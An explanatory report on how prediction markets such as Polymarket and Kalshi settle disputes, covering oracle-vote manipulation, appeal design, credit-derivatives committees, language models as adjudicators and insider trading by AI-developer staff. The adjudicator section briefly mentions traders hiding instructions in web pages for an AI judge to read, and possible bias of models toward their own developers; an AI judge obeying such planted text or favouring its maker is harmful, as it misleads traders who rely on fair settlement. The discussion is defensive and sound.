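In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying deal existed, but someone proposed resolving the market as Yes. Others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters chose Yes. One large token holder cast about five million tokens from three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" but didn't refund the traders who lost.

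The large holder, with 25% of the votes, couldn't have done this alone. Yes needed 65% to win, so it also needed 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points, more than half of everyone else's votes. Some of those voters may have believed the deal was close enough. Others may have expected Yes to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty. An approved list of proposers might have prevented the premature proposal, but it wouldn't have affected the vote.

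The dispute over President Zelensky's suit in July 2025 was a different kind of failure from the minerals question, which had a clear answer that the voters got wrong. According to Shepstone, an initial answer of Yes became No after UMA's vote. Polymarket let the No stand. Liu and colleagues list this market among those whose rules may not give a single correct answer. Honest voters could not have fixed that, because they would still have had to decide what counts as a suit.

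Kalshi's best-documented mistake came in January 2026, when it wrongly settled several markets on how many games each American football team would win. Some customers had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, and the team won 12. Kalshi returned their stakes but didn't pay their winnings. Someone who had bought 100 contracts at 40 cents would have received $40 instead of $100. A Kalshi moderator said the markets had been "erroneously determined early". After a report by the journalist Dustin Gouker drew more than a million views, Kalshi emailed the customers and paid them the full $1 per contract.

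That was the right result, but it took publicity, and a mistake in a market with 50 traders might never attract any. Kalshi also doesn't always back down: it insisted that it had correctly settled its contract on the Oscars audience, which relied on a newspaper figure that was replaced the next day. It has since expanded its enforcement staff, and by April 2026 it was hiring a team to handle sports outcomes and unusual cases.

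Some disputes go to court. Liu and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that traders had sued Polymarket over a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds Bitcoin, would sell any. The company sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and the market resolved to No. The same problem could arise with AI contracts if, for example, a developer reached a capability in December and announced it in January. A contract with a December deadline would need to state which date counts.

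Courts and regulators can also override a venue without disputing the outcome of an event, so a trader can predict correctly and still not get paid. In July 2026, a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to unwind some residents' sports trades, and Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to liquidate them. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended that rule and told Kalshi to honour the trades. Law360's *Kalshi Unwound Mich. Trades Before CFTC Order, Court Told* reports that Kalshi told the judge it could not reinstate the trades.

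### What voters stand to gain

UMA's voters may hold contracts in the markets they decide. A voter with a large bet on No has a direct reason to vote No, and a bettor without tokens can pay a voter to do so.

Liu and colleagues give a simple test of whether this is dangerous. Let *W* be the value of all the tokens that could take part in the vote, and let *α* be the share needed to control it. An attacker needs tokens worth *αW*. If π is the most that the attacker could gain from a false result, the market is safe when

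*αW* ≥ π,

provided that the attacker would lose those tokens after cheating. For example, if voters have staked $20 million and the threshold is 65%, control takes $13 million in tokens. This is enough to protect a market with $10 million at stake, but not one with $15 million.

The team applied the test to 3,029 challenged markets, using open interest, the total value of contracts not yet settled, as the possible gain. The possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote in 24 of these markets (0.8%). Open interest probably overstates the gain, since an attacker is unlikely to be able to buy every losing contract cheaply.

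On the other hand, it overstates the cost, because UMA penalises the minority even when the majority is dishonest. Successful attackers keep their stake and lose money only if the scandal lowers the token's price. Suppose a voter has $3 million in tokens, enough to tip a close vote, and buys 500,000 contracts at 5 cents each for $25,000. If the voter's side wins, the contracts bring a profit of $475,000. A 5% fall in the token's price would cost the voter $150,000, leaving $325,000.

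The market-by-market comparison by Liu and colleagues is a better guide than Shepstone's more dramatic one. Shepstone compares the value of half of all UMA tokens in early 2026, about $22 million, with the roughly $330 million that Polymarket held. An attacker can't take all of that $330 million with one vote, and trying to buy half of the tokens would drive up their price.

Buying control of a vote probably wouldn't make sense for most AI contracts. Even the busiest monthly leaderboard contest had only $36 million in trading, and its open interest was probably much lower because the same contracts can change hands many times. The more realistic danger is that a large holder who already has the tokens could tip a vote on an ambiguous question, such as whether a company has announced AGI.

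Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because a person with three accounts doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. It is also hard to prove. After a $3.5 million market on whether gold was missing from Fort Knox resolved to No, users alleged that large UMA holders had coordinated with insiders. Similar votes could mean collusion, but voters who had all read the same evidence would also be likely to vote alike.

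### What venues and their partners stand to gain

Venues earn trading fees that normally don't depend on which side wins, so a venue without positions of its own has little direct reason to prefer Yes or No. But it does have a reason to write exciting market titles, keep markets open and settle them cheaply.

Kalshi also has a reason not to admit mistakes. To correct a market after paying the wrong side, it must either take money back from those customers or pay the right side from its own funds. If it wrongly paid No on a market with 200,000 Yes contracts, paying the Yes holders in full would cost $200,000. Kalshi may find that worthwhile if a million people have read about the mistake, but less so if only a few customers have complained. The attorney general of Massachusetts argued more broadly in a complaint against Kalshi that it "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis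 for settlement" and isn't an independent intermediary.

Liu and colleagues rate Kalshi more favourably. In their comparison of settlement systems, they give a company that decides outcomes itself full marks for preventing both honest errors and manipulation, because they assume the company is trustworthy. The football refunds show that Kalshi's staff can make errors, and the comparison doesn't test whether they would favour the company's interests.

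The conflict grows if the venue depends on particular traders. Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, so that other customers can trade without waiting. Kalshi gives them financial incentives and monitors their performance under a programme it filed with the CFTC (Kalshi, 2024). Since November 2024, it has also let them build up larger positions in markets where they must keep offering prices. At the same time, it replaced fixed position limits on many contracts with levels above which it may intervene.

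These arrangements help small AI markets function, but they can give Kalshi a reason to favour one side when an outcome is ambiguous. If a market maker that Kalshi wants to keep holds 50,000 more Yes contracts than No contracts, that firm receives $50,000 more from a Yes settlement than from a No settlement. This report has no evidence that Kalshi has ever favoured a market maker, but traders on the other side can't check because Kalshi makes its decisions internally.

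News organizations can have a similar conflict. Kalshi uses the Associated Press, ESPN, The Wall Street Journal and Fox Sports as sources for sports contracts, and press reports also decide many questions about AI. If a venue paid one of these organizations to publish its prices, the organization would have a financial interest in the venue's success while its reporters supplied the facts that settle bets. That interest could affect how an editor words a headline on whether a company has "achieved AGI", and the wording might decide the contract. It probably wouldn't affect how the organization reports a football score.

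A venue that trades on its own markets has the most direct conflict, because it can win or lose money on its own decision. Yang's *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* reports that some prediction-market companies have trading arms and that regulators are examining them. Kalshi's 2024 rulebook limits trading by affiliates and has a rule on votes by board members with an interest in the matter. These rules reduce the danger, but Kalshi enforces them itself. If a trading arm held Yes contracts on an AGI announcement, even an honest ruling of Yes would look suspicious to traders who had bet on No.

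## How would independent settlement review work?

In an independent settlement review, people with no stake in the market, the venue or the source check how the market was resolved. Neither Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee nor UMA's voters meet that standard, so the evidence on how such a review would work has to come from other sources. Credit markets have used panels to decide disputed outcomes since 2009, and researchers have recently proposed a more secure form of token vote and tested language models as judges.

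### Who counts as independent

A reviewer should hold no contracts on the outcome or on closely related outcomes, at any venue. Someone who has bet on Google in Polymarket's December contest shouldn't rule on Kalshi's, because both depend on the same leaderboard. The reviewer should be paid the same whichever side wins, and shouldn't work for the venue, the resolution source or any company the contract names. For a contract on the top AI model, this excludes anyone who works for Arena or for a developer on the list.

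Former employees are a harder case, since they may still own shares in the company or hope to return. Credit markets bar outside reviewers who have worked for a panel member in the past three years. A similar rule for AI contracts would exclude many people who know the subject well, but most reviews don't need them. A retired judge can check whether a model ranked first in a table at noon, and can hear from experts on whether a company's statement amounts to a claim of AGI.

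Some conflicts of interest are so small that disclosing them is enough. Suppose a reviewer has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 5% of its money in Google's parent company. If the result of a leaderboard contest moved the share price by 0.1%, the reviewer would gain or lose $5. A reviewer who owns $100,000 of the shares directly should step aside. They would gain or lose only $100 from the same price change, but the losing traders would have a fair reason to doubt the ruling.

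If a venue appoints its reviewers and can drop one after an unwelcome ruling, reviewers have a reason to please it. Fixed terms and random selection from a published pool make it harder for the venue to drop reviewers over their rulings.

### What credit markets do

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. As with an event contract, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Traders once had to settle this among themselves and often disagreed. Since 2009, panels called Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided for the whole market. O'Malia (2025), in *Strengthening DC Governance*, argues that clearing, in which a central body stands between buyers and sellers, would be impossible without a single decision for everyone. O'Malia runs the International Swaps and Derivatives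 Association (ISDA), the industry body behind the committees.

Each committee was designed to have ten banks and five investment managers, according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). Only the firms' lawyers, not their traders, may take part. A decision needs 80% of the votes, so when all 15 members vote, 12 must agree and any four can block it. If the vote is inconclusive, the question goes to outside reviewers.

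The committees work to short deadlines. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a question normally lapses unless a voting member agrees within two business days to take it up. The committee must then vote by the end of the second business day after its first meeting on the question, unless 80% of members agree to extend the deadline.

Outside review takes longer. Three reviewers, usually senior lawyers or people with at least ten years of relevant experience, hear from advocates for each side. They must disclose any conflict of interest, including investments in the company concerned, and may step aside. Written arguments are due within seven business days of the referral, and a decision is due within another five. The committee's administrator publishes the briefs. The reviewers may consider only information the committee had when it voted, but the question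 can go back to the committee if significant new information emerges. A similar limit on evidence would stop a losing trader from using a later revision of a leaderboard to reopen a bet.

The main criticism is that the firms on the committees often hold positions in the contracts they rule on. A member may abstain only if the ruling is about that member or a company in its group. Otherwise it has to vote, even if it stands to gain. Simon Firth, who led a review of the system for the law firm Linklaters, told an industry meeting that the members had handled their conflicts well but that the arrangement "looks pretty funny" to an outsider. Firth also said regulators would like the committees to be completely independent.

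Linklaters found the process effective overall and didn't recommend going that far. It proposed adding up to three independent members, one of them as chair, and letting a simple majority refer a question to outsiders, according to Mondaq's *Comprehensive Review of the Functioning of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees*. In IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals*, Firth says a couple of committee members had asked for a way to pass difficult decisions on. One obstacle is that retired judges who can sit at short notice are expensive and hard to find.

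The industry has since moved some of the oversight away from the voters, although firms that may hold positions still vote. In July 2025 the determinations committees voted to create a separate governance committee. According to the law firm Ashurst, members of the governance committee can't also represent their firms on a determinations committee and must step aside where they have a conflict. Most of them still come from banks and investment firms. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence would be the determinations committees' independent administrator, although S&P Global also has a representative on the governance committee.

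An AI version of these committees would put OpenAI, Google and some large traders on the panel that decides whose model won. They would know the subject, and the 80% rule would stop any one member from deciding alone, but it wouldn't stop 12 of the 15 who had bet on the same side. Banks have a reason to protect the credit market's reputation because they earn money from it year after year. An AI developer earns little or nothing from prediction markets, so it has less to lose if traders stop trusting those markets.

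The best evidence may also be private, both for the committees and for anyone reviewing an AI accident. In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the committees to draft rules for receiving information that its owner is free to share with them or their lawyers. A panel on an AI contract could likewise read a developer's logs in confidence and publish only its findings. Its rulings would probably be more accurate, but traders would have to take some of the evidence on trust.

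### Designing an appeal

A venue that wants independent review has to make several choices, and each option has a cost.

| Choice | One option | Its cost | The other option | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Only holders of the contract | Nobody may be watching a small market | Anyone | More weak appeals |
| Deposit | Low | More weak appeals | High | Small traders can't afford it |
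| Deadline | Hours | Many holders miss it | Days | The result stays uncertain for longer |
| Time of review | Before payout | Traders' money stays locked up | After payout | Someone has to pay for corrections |
| Standard of review | Reverse only clear errors | Some wrong decisions stand | Decide afresh | Reviewers reverse some correct decisions |
| Reasons | None published | Traders can't learn how reviewers read the rules | Published in full | More time and legal work |
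| Who pays for errors | The venue | It has a reason to resist admitting them | A fund built from fees | Every trader pays |

The deposit has the largest effect on who appeals. Suppose three reviewers each spend four hours on a case at $200 an hour, for a total of $2,400, and the appellant must deposit that amount and forfeit it if the appeal fails. By the same reasoning as for UMA's $750 bond, a trader with 100 contracts would need to be 96% sure of winning for an appeal to be worthwhile. If 24 such traders shared the deposit, they would need to be only 50% sure. Giving small traders a week to find each other would therefore help them more than modestly cutting the deposit.

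Under ISDA's rules, a firm that unsuccessfully challenges the list of bonds that count in a settlement pays the reasonable costs of the legal advice its challenge required. A fixed deposit is better for prediction markets, because a trader with $40 at stake can't absorb an open-ended bill the way a bank can. The venue could also refund the deposit whenever at least one reviewer sides with the appellant, since the appeal was clearly not frivolous.

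Rahman and colleagues favour larger panels and higher deposits at each further appeal. Three people might hear a first appeal and seven a second. Someone trying to buy the result would then have to bribe a majority of each panel, two people at first and then four. Most cases would end with the smaller, cheaper panel.

Reviewing a settlement before payout costs traders little. Suppose a market holds $1 million and an appeal takes 16 days, about as long as outside review of a credit default. At an interest rate of 5%, the delay costs holders about $2,200 in total, or 22 cents for every $100 they are owed. The greater inconvenience is that traders can't use the money for other bets. If only appealed markets have to wait, few traders will notice the delay.

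A small levy on trading could fund corrections after payout. A levy of 0.1% on the $202 million traded in Polymarket's leaderboard contests over fifteen months would have raised about $202,000, enough for 84 reviews at $2,400 each. But correcting one wrong payout in a market with 200,000 winning contracts would use up almost all of that money. A fund of this size is therefore better suited to paying reviewers to prevent errors than to compensating traders for them.

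The right standard of review depends on the question. Reviewers who check a number on a saved copy of a web page should decide afresh, because they will almost never be wrong. When a contract needs judgement, there is a case for reversing only clear errors. Suppose the original decision was right in 80 out of 100 appealed cases. Reviewers who decide afresh and are right 90% of the time would correct 18 of the 20 errors but also reverse eight correct decisions, leaving 90 correct results. Reviewers who reverse only clear errors might correct ten errors and reverse one correct decision, leaving 89. The second standard would overturn 11 decisions instead of 26 and make outcomes easier to predict.

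### A staked vote with a second tier

Liu and colleagues propose combining a token vote with a small trusted panel. The process is much like Polymarket's until token holders have voted on a disputed outcome. Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can then post another bond and appeal to the panel. If the panel agrees, the voters who supported the false outcome lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the traders they harmed.

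Unlike UMA's penalty, this one applies even if those voters were in the majority. It deters cheating only if enough money is at risk. Rearranging the team's test *αW* ≥ π, where *α* is the share of the votes needed for control and π is the possible gain, shows that voters must together commit at least

*r* = π / *α*.

If an attacker could gain $2 million and half of the votes decide the outcome, voters must commit $4 million in total to make an attack unprofitable. The attacker would then need $2 million in stake and would lose all of it, which cancels the gain. If voters committed only $3 million, an attacker could gain $2 million by risking $1.5 million. At UMA's 65% threshold, the requirement falls to about $3.1 million because an attacker needs a larger share of the votes.

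The same stake may back several markets at once, within limits. Suppose a voter with $1 million is the only backer of two markets that each require $600,000. Either market is safe alone, but together they need $1.2 million, so the protocol would make one wait. If a market needs more than all the stake in the system, waiting won't help, and the second tier could decide it directly.

To attract voters, the protocol offers a fixed reward for each disputed market and divides it in proportion to stake. A voter takes part if the expected share covers the cost of checking the evidence. For example, if four voters have equal stakes and each would spend $4 worth of time checking, a $16 reward is enough.

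Liu and colleagues simulated these rewards for about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets, leaving out the 24 that UMA's voters had too little stake to secure. The table shows the reward that would have been enough for 99% of the rest.

| Average cost of checking, per voter | What the cost represents | Reward |
|---:|---|---:|
| $0.20 | A check with help from AI | About $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
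| $4 | Twenty minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

Even the largest of these is less than the $750 bond that the loser of a UMA dispute forfeits. But the simulation probably underestimates the cost of reviewing difficult AI contracts. No simulated voter had a cost above $16, which pays for 80 minutes of work at the study's wage of $12 an hour, or about five minutes from an expert who charges $200 an hour. Checking whether an AI agent caused a security breach would take much longer.

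The simulation also leaves out the cost of locking up the stake. At 5% interest, keeping $4 million locked for the study's 48-hour review window costs about $1,100, more than twice the highest reward in the table. The omission matters less if voters would have kept their tokens staked anyway.

The rewards are small partly because one or a few large voters are often enough to secure a market. That saves money, but very few people may check the answer, and the system then relies heavily on the second tier to catch their mistakes.

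The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result in time and that the second tier always identifies and penalises the false votes. The study doesn't specify who would sit on that tier, so the protocol still needs independent reviewers. If an attacker had only an 80% chance of being caught, the attacker's expected loss would fall by a fifth, and the example above would need $5 million in stake instead of $4 million.

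A successful appeal doesn't change the payout either. Traders get their money quickly, but the official result stays wrong, and anyone who loses money because of it must rely on compensation. In the $4 million example, an attacker with exactly half of the stake would lose $2 million, just enough to cover $2 million in traders' losses.

The protocol covers only markets with one correct answer that voters can find from public evidence. It would suit a leaderboard contest or a release date. It couldn't fairly penalise anyone for misjudging whether "Welcome to the AGI era" is an announcement of AGI, because honest voters could disagree.

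### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can read a contract's rule and search for evidence in seconds, for a few cents or less. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. Each model received the same search results, up to ten sources per question, and had to answer Yes or No. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The third is called GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables.

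Each model alone agreed with Kalshi's settlement on 81% to 82% of the questions. Combining their votes, weighted by confidence, raised this to 83.4%. Answering No every time would have scored 59%. Combining votes helped little because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

Many of the failures came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No, treating the lack of a report as proof that the event hadn't happened. The same could easily happen with a contract on whether a model passes a benchmark threshold, if the search finds old predictions but not the new score.

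The combined vote did worst in some of the categories closest to AI contracts. It was right on 58% of 50 questions about companies and 60% of ten about science and technology. Samples this small give only a rough estimate, but these results don't support letting models like these settle AI markets alone.

Kota also tried letting the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading the others. The study's figures don't support this explanation well, because the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the fall must have happened before the debate. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in this run and 88% of the time in the run without debate, although the first round was meant to be identical in both. The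 test therefore shows that debate didn't help, but not that it does much harm.

The most useful result is a rule for when to call in a person. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota compared two ways of settling questions automatically:

| Settle automatically if | Questions settled | Wrong answers among them | Questions left for people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
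| All three models agree | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| All three agree and their average confidence is high | 563 | 12 | 626 |

The stricter rule cuts wrong answers by about 90% but triples the work for people. If people got 99% of their 626 questions right, the whole system would make about 18 errors in 1,189 questions, which is still too many for automatic payouts without an appeal. Kota also tested the threshold for "high" confidence on the same questions used to set it, so it may work less well on new questions.

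Disputed markets are a harder test. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's result most often (90% of cases) and a search version of GPT-4o least often (71%). Some models were also inconsistent. GPT-4o gave the same answer three times in a row in only 64% of cases, while Qwen Max did so in 96%.

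The study measures agreement with UMA, which can differ from accuracy. In a case like the Ukrainian minerals deal, where UMA's voters chose a false answer, a model that gave the right one would be marked wrong. The study also can't show whether the models or the voters were right in the 10% to 29% of cases where they disagreed. Those cases would be the most valuable ones for an independent panel to review.

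Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a contract's text which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of UMA's votes concern answers that someone proposed too early, which a model can't foresee from a contract's wording, so the low accuracy is less surprising. A model might still help find missing tie-breaks or undefined terms.

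All the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, especially if they could keep searching until they found the right page. But venues will still need to protect the evidence, because a trader with 50,000 contracts could publish false reports or hide instructions in a web page, hoping an AI judge will read them. A venue should therefore save the evidence a model used, let the model answer "too early" or "unclear", and leave enough time for a person to object.

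### Can a model judge its own developer?

Under the criteria for human reviewers, an AI model should be disqualified from settling a contract that names its developer. This would rule out using Claude to decide whether Anthropic had the top model, or GPT-6 to decide whether OpenAI had announced AGI. The developer trained the model, can update it and may benefit from the answer, even though the model itself holds no contracts. If the model runs on the developer's servers, some employees might also be able to see the ruling before traders do.

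Neither Kota nor Wen and colleagues measured whether models favour their own developers. A venue could test this by taking a few hundred past cases, swapping the companies' names throughout the rule and the evidence, and asking the model for a new ruling. If a model rules for OpenAI but against Google on the same evidence, the venue shouldn't use that model. The test works best with invented or obscure cases, because a model's training data may include the real result of a famous one.

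Using a rival's model replaces one conflict of interest with another. On a panel of models from five developers, including OpenAI, one model might be biased towards OpenAI and the other four might be biased against it. A neutral model is also hard to find for a contest that includes every leading developer.

An open-weight model avoids some of these problems. The venue can download one version before trading starts and run it on its own computers, so the developer can't change the model or see the question. Traders can run the same version to check the ruling. But any bias from training remains, and traders can test in advance which evidence would change the answer. For a leaderboard contest, a short program that reads the table is better than any language model because it doesn't make judgements that could be biased.

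### How much review can a small market afford?

A review is worth its cost if

*d* × *M* > *K*,

where *M* is the money that a wrong result would send to the wrong people, *d* is how much the review raises the chance of a correct result, and *K* is what the review costs. If a $2,400 panel raises that chance by ten percentage points, *M* must be more than $24,000. The monthly leaderboard contests may often pass this test. Many other AI contracts would not, including the one on ByteDance, which had drawn only $594 in trades.

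Even a small market can afford independent review. If someone outside the venue spends 15 minutes comparing the rule with a saved copy of the source page, at $60 an hour, the review costs $15. If review prevents one error in every hundred markets, it breaks even when each market has $1,500 at stake. It would catch a misread table or an early settlement, like the one in Kalshi's football markets, but not a dispute about what a rule means.

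Venues could also share a panel, as the whole credit market does. Kalshi, Polymarket and the apps that resell their contracts often list bets on the same AI event. One panel could establish what OpenAI released and when, then apply each venue's rule to those facts. Splitting a $2,400 review among four markets would cost each one $600. But a factual mistake would affect all four, so the panel should publish its findings and allow a short period for objections before anyone gets paid.

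The formula leaves out deterrence. A venue that knows outsiders may check any decision has a reason to be careful with all of them. Random checks could provide some of this deterrence cheaply. If reviewers examined one in twenty small markets at $2,400 each, the average cost would be $120 per market, which is still too much for a market with $594 in trades but might be reasonable for one with $89,000.

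A trader who wins a five-minute Bitcoin bet may want to use the money again at once, but someone who has waited a year to learn whether a company reached AGI can probably wait another two weeks for the payout. Long-running contracts are also the most likely to need judgement, so they are the best suited to review before payout.

The review process has to end at some point, however. If appeals can continue indefinitely, traders with losing positions have a reason to delay, and a contract's price depends partly on how long the dispute will last. ISDA's committees don't reopen a decision unless new information appears. A venue that has already paid out needs an even stricter rule. It can respond to a late correction with compensation or an amended public record, but it shouldn't take money back from people who traded in good faith.

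## Have employees of AI developers traded on what they know?

At least one employee probably has. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for misusing confidential information in connection with prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over $2.75 million in bets. The Google case is still undecided, and most of the other evidence is well-timed bets from anonymous accounts.

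An employer or a prosecutor can link a named person to an account and to a confidential file. A statistical flag or a run of winning bets shows only that someone traded unusually or won.

| Episode | Evidence | Trader publicly identified? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissal, early 2026 | Employer's finding | No |
| Bets on Google's Year in Search, late 2025 | Criminal and civil complaints, not yet proved | Yes |
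| 77 positions on OpenAI events since March 2023 | Statistical flag | No |
| Bets on the launch of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Good timing | No |

### OpenAI's dismissal of an employee

An internal investigation at OpenAI found that an employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which summarises a Wired report. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, discussed the case in an internal memo, and a spokesperson said that company policy prohibits such conduct (VCPost, *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading*, 2026).

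OpenAI did not name the employee or say publicly which contracts were involved, how much money the employee made or what the confidential information was. The phrase "in connection with" could cover tipping off a friend as well as placing a bet, and "e.g." means the bets may not have been on Polymarket.

The finding is still fairly strong evidence. OpenAI could question the employee and check which files they had opened, and it had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing story about its own staff. But nobody outside the company has tested the finding, and an employer can dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. Press coverage of the dismissal also described suspicious wallets that had bet on OpenAI's launches, but no public evidence connects the employee to them.

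### The case against a Google engineer

Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, its list of the year's top trending searches. In 2025 Polymarket listed contracts on questions such as who would be the most-searched person and who would make the top five. An account called AlphaRaccoon won more than $1 million on them.

Edelstein (2026) recalls that when the AlphaRaccoon story broke in December 2025, people were asking whether the account belonged to a Google insider and whether anyone could do anything about it. At first, the only evidence against the account was its success. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, alleging that he ran the account. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged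 With Insider Trading* that he risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The CFTC filed a civil case the same day, seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban. The allegations in both cases remain unproven.

The alleged timing of Spagnuolo's bets is the most damaging part of the case because it makes a lucky guess unlikely. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* (2026), the complaints allege that he opened the confidential data on 15 October and began betting the next day. They also allege that he looked again on 27 November, saw that the singer D4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, and bet on D4vd about three hours later, at a price that implied D4vd had almost no chance.

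The totals suggest that only part of the money went on outcomes that traders thought unlikely, though Morrison Foerster describes the bets that way. A winning bet at 50 cents or less at least doubles the stake, while the account's overall gain was about 44%. If nearly all the bets won, as the complaints allege, more than half the money probably went on outcomes that traders already expected, such as No on a celebrity who was unlikely to make the list. An AI developer's employee who knows that a launch has slipped could likewise buy No at 80 cents and make a 25% gain that looks unremarkable.

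Google said it had cooperated with the investigation and put the engineer on leave. It also said he had used "a tool available to all employees", according to Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, but the FBI referred to his "elevated access". If Google's description is right, anyone on its staff could have placed these bets. Similarly, any employee of an AI developer could bet on a model launch using inside information if the developer kept its release calendar where all its staff could read it.

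On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They did not outright deny that he had used internal information. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argued that:

- the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of derivative that US commodities law covers
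- the US has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign platform
- the search data had no commercial value to Google

The motion appears to be undecided as of early December. If the lawyers win on any of these points, the court may never decide whether he traded on the data, so a dismissal would not show that he hadn't. The question about swaps also arises in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that his trial is due to open in New York with that question still unresolved.

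The Google case was the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). It appears to be the only court case yet against an employee of a frontier AI developer, though it isn't about AI. It is better evidence of what an employee with access can do than of how often people trade on model launches.

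Exchanges can bring cases too. Kalshi fined and suspended an editor for the YouTuber MrBeast after its surveillance team noticed "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds" (CBS News' *Kalshi fines and suspends MrBeast employee for insider trading*). Kalshi identified the trader and his employer, and found that he had traded on information from his job. No exchange appears to have announced a similar case against an AI developer's employee.

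### Anonymous bets on OpenAI's launches

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can search them for suspicious patterns. The records identify each account, called a wallet, by a string of characters and don't name its owner. Unusual Whales, a data company best known for its reports on stock trading by members of Congress, had launched a tool for spotting suspected insider bets by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026).

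The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider bets on OpenAI since March 2023. It looked at signs such as account age, trading history and clusters of similar bets. The flagged positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. VCPost describes a new wallet that won more than $16,000 on Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. The press covered the negotiations over his return closely, so the trader may have followed the news.

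The most striking cluster of bets came before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. In the 40 hours before the announcement, 13 wallets with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, an average of about $23,800 each. Few people would open an account and immediately bet that much on a software release without a strong reason to expect it.

The traders may not have worked at OpenAI. Journalists, contractors and business partners may also know about a launch so close to its date, and any of them could have told someone else. All 13 wallets could belong to one person, or to experienced traders who open a new wallet for each large bet to protect their privacy.

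The price of a bet can help show how surprising it was. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that a monitoring tool called Insider Finder flagged a new wallet that had bet $40,000 on the browser's launch and made $7,000. If the trader held the contracts until they paid out, they bought them at an average of 40,000 / 47,000, or about 85 cents each. At that price, other traders already thought the launch very likely. The bettor may have relied on the same public clues as they did, although earlier insiders could also have pushed the price up.

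The evidence about GPT-5.2 is weaker. In the week before its launch, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as The Information reported. The four wins are not independent evidence, because the accounts all bet on the same event and could only win or lose together. If the price was 50 cents, the chance that all four would win by luck was 50%, not one in 16. A record of correct bets on several separate launches would be much stronger evidence.

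The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, looks for such records. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* profiles a likely insider as a wallet that trades in few markets, on very few topics, and wins more than 75% of its long-shot bets, defined as bets of more than $2,500 at 35 cents or less. This profile would miss the $40,000 browser bet because its price was too high. It can also catch lucky traders. If 10,000 traders each made four unrelated bets at 35 cents, about 150 would win all four by luck.

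Another problem is that professional traders and automated wallets appear to copy likely insiders on military and defence markets, according to the group's announcement of the same report, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. In the Google case, Allyn reports that Discord users were similarly telling each other to check AlphaRaccoon's account before the results came out. Anyone who then copied its bets would have traded on Google's data indirectly, without seeing it or knowing for certain that AlphaRaccoon had.

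A trader who had confidential information may still not have broken the law. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that under US commodities law, trading on such information is generally illegal only if it involves deception in breach of a duty to the information's source.

Flags are still useful as a reason to investigate. Online speculation about AlphaRaccoon came before the government's investigation and, according to the CFTC's complaint, informed it. Investigators then had a record of when an employee opened the file, which no blockchain analyst could get.

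### Attempts to measure informed trading

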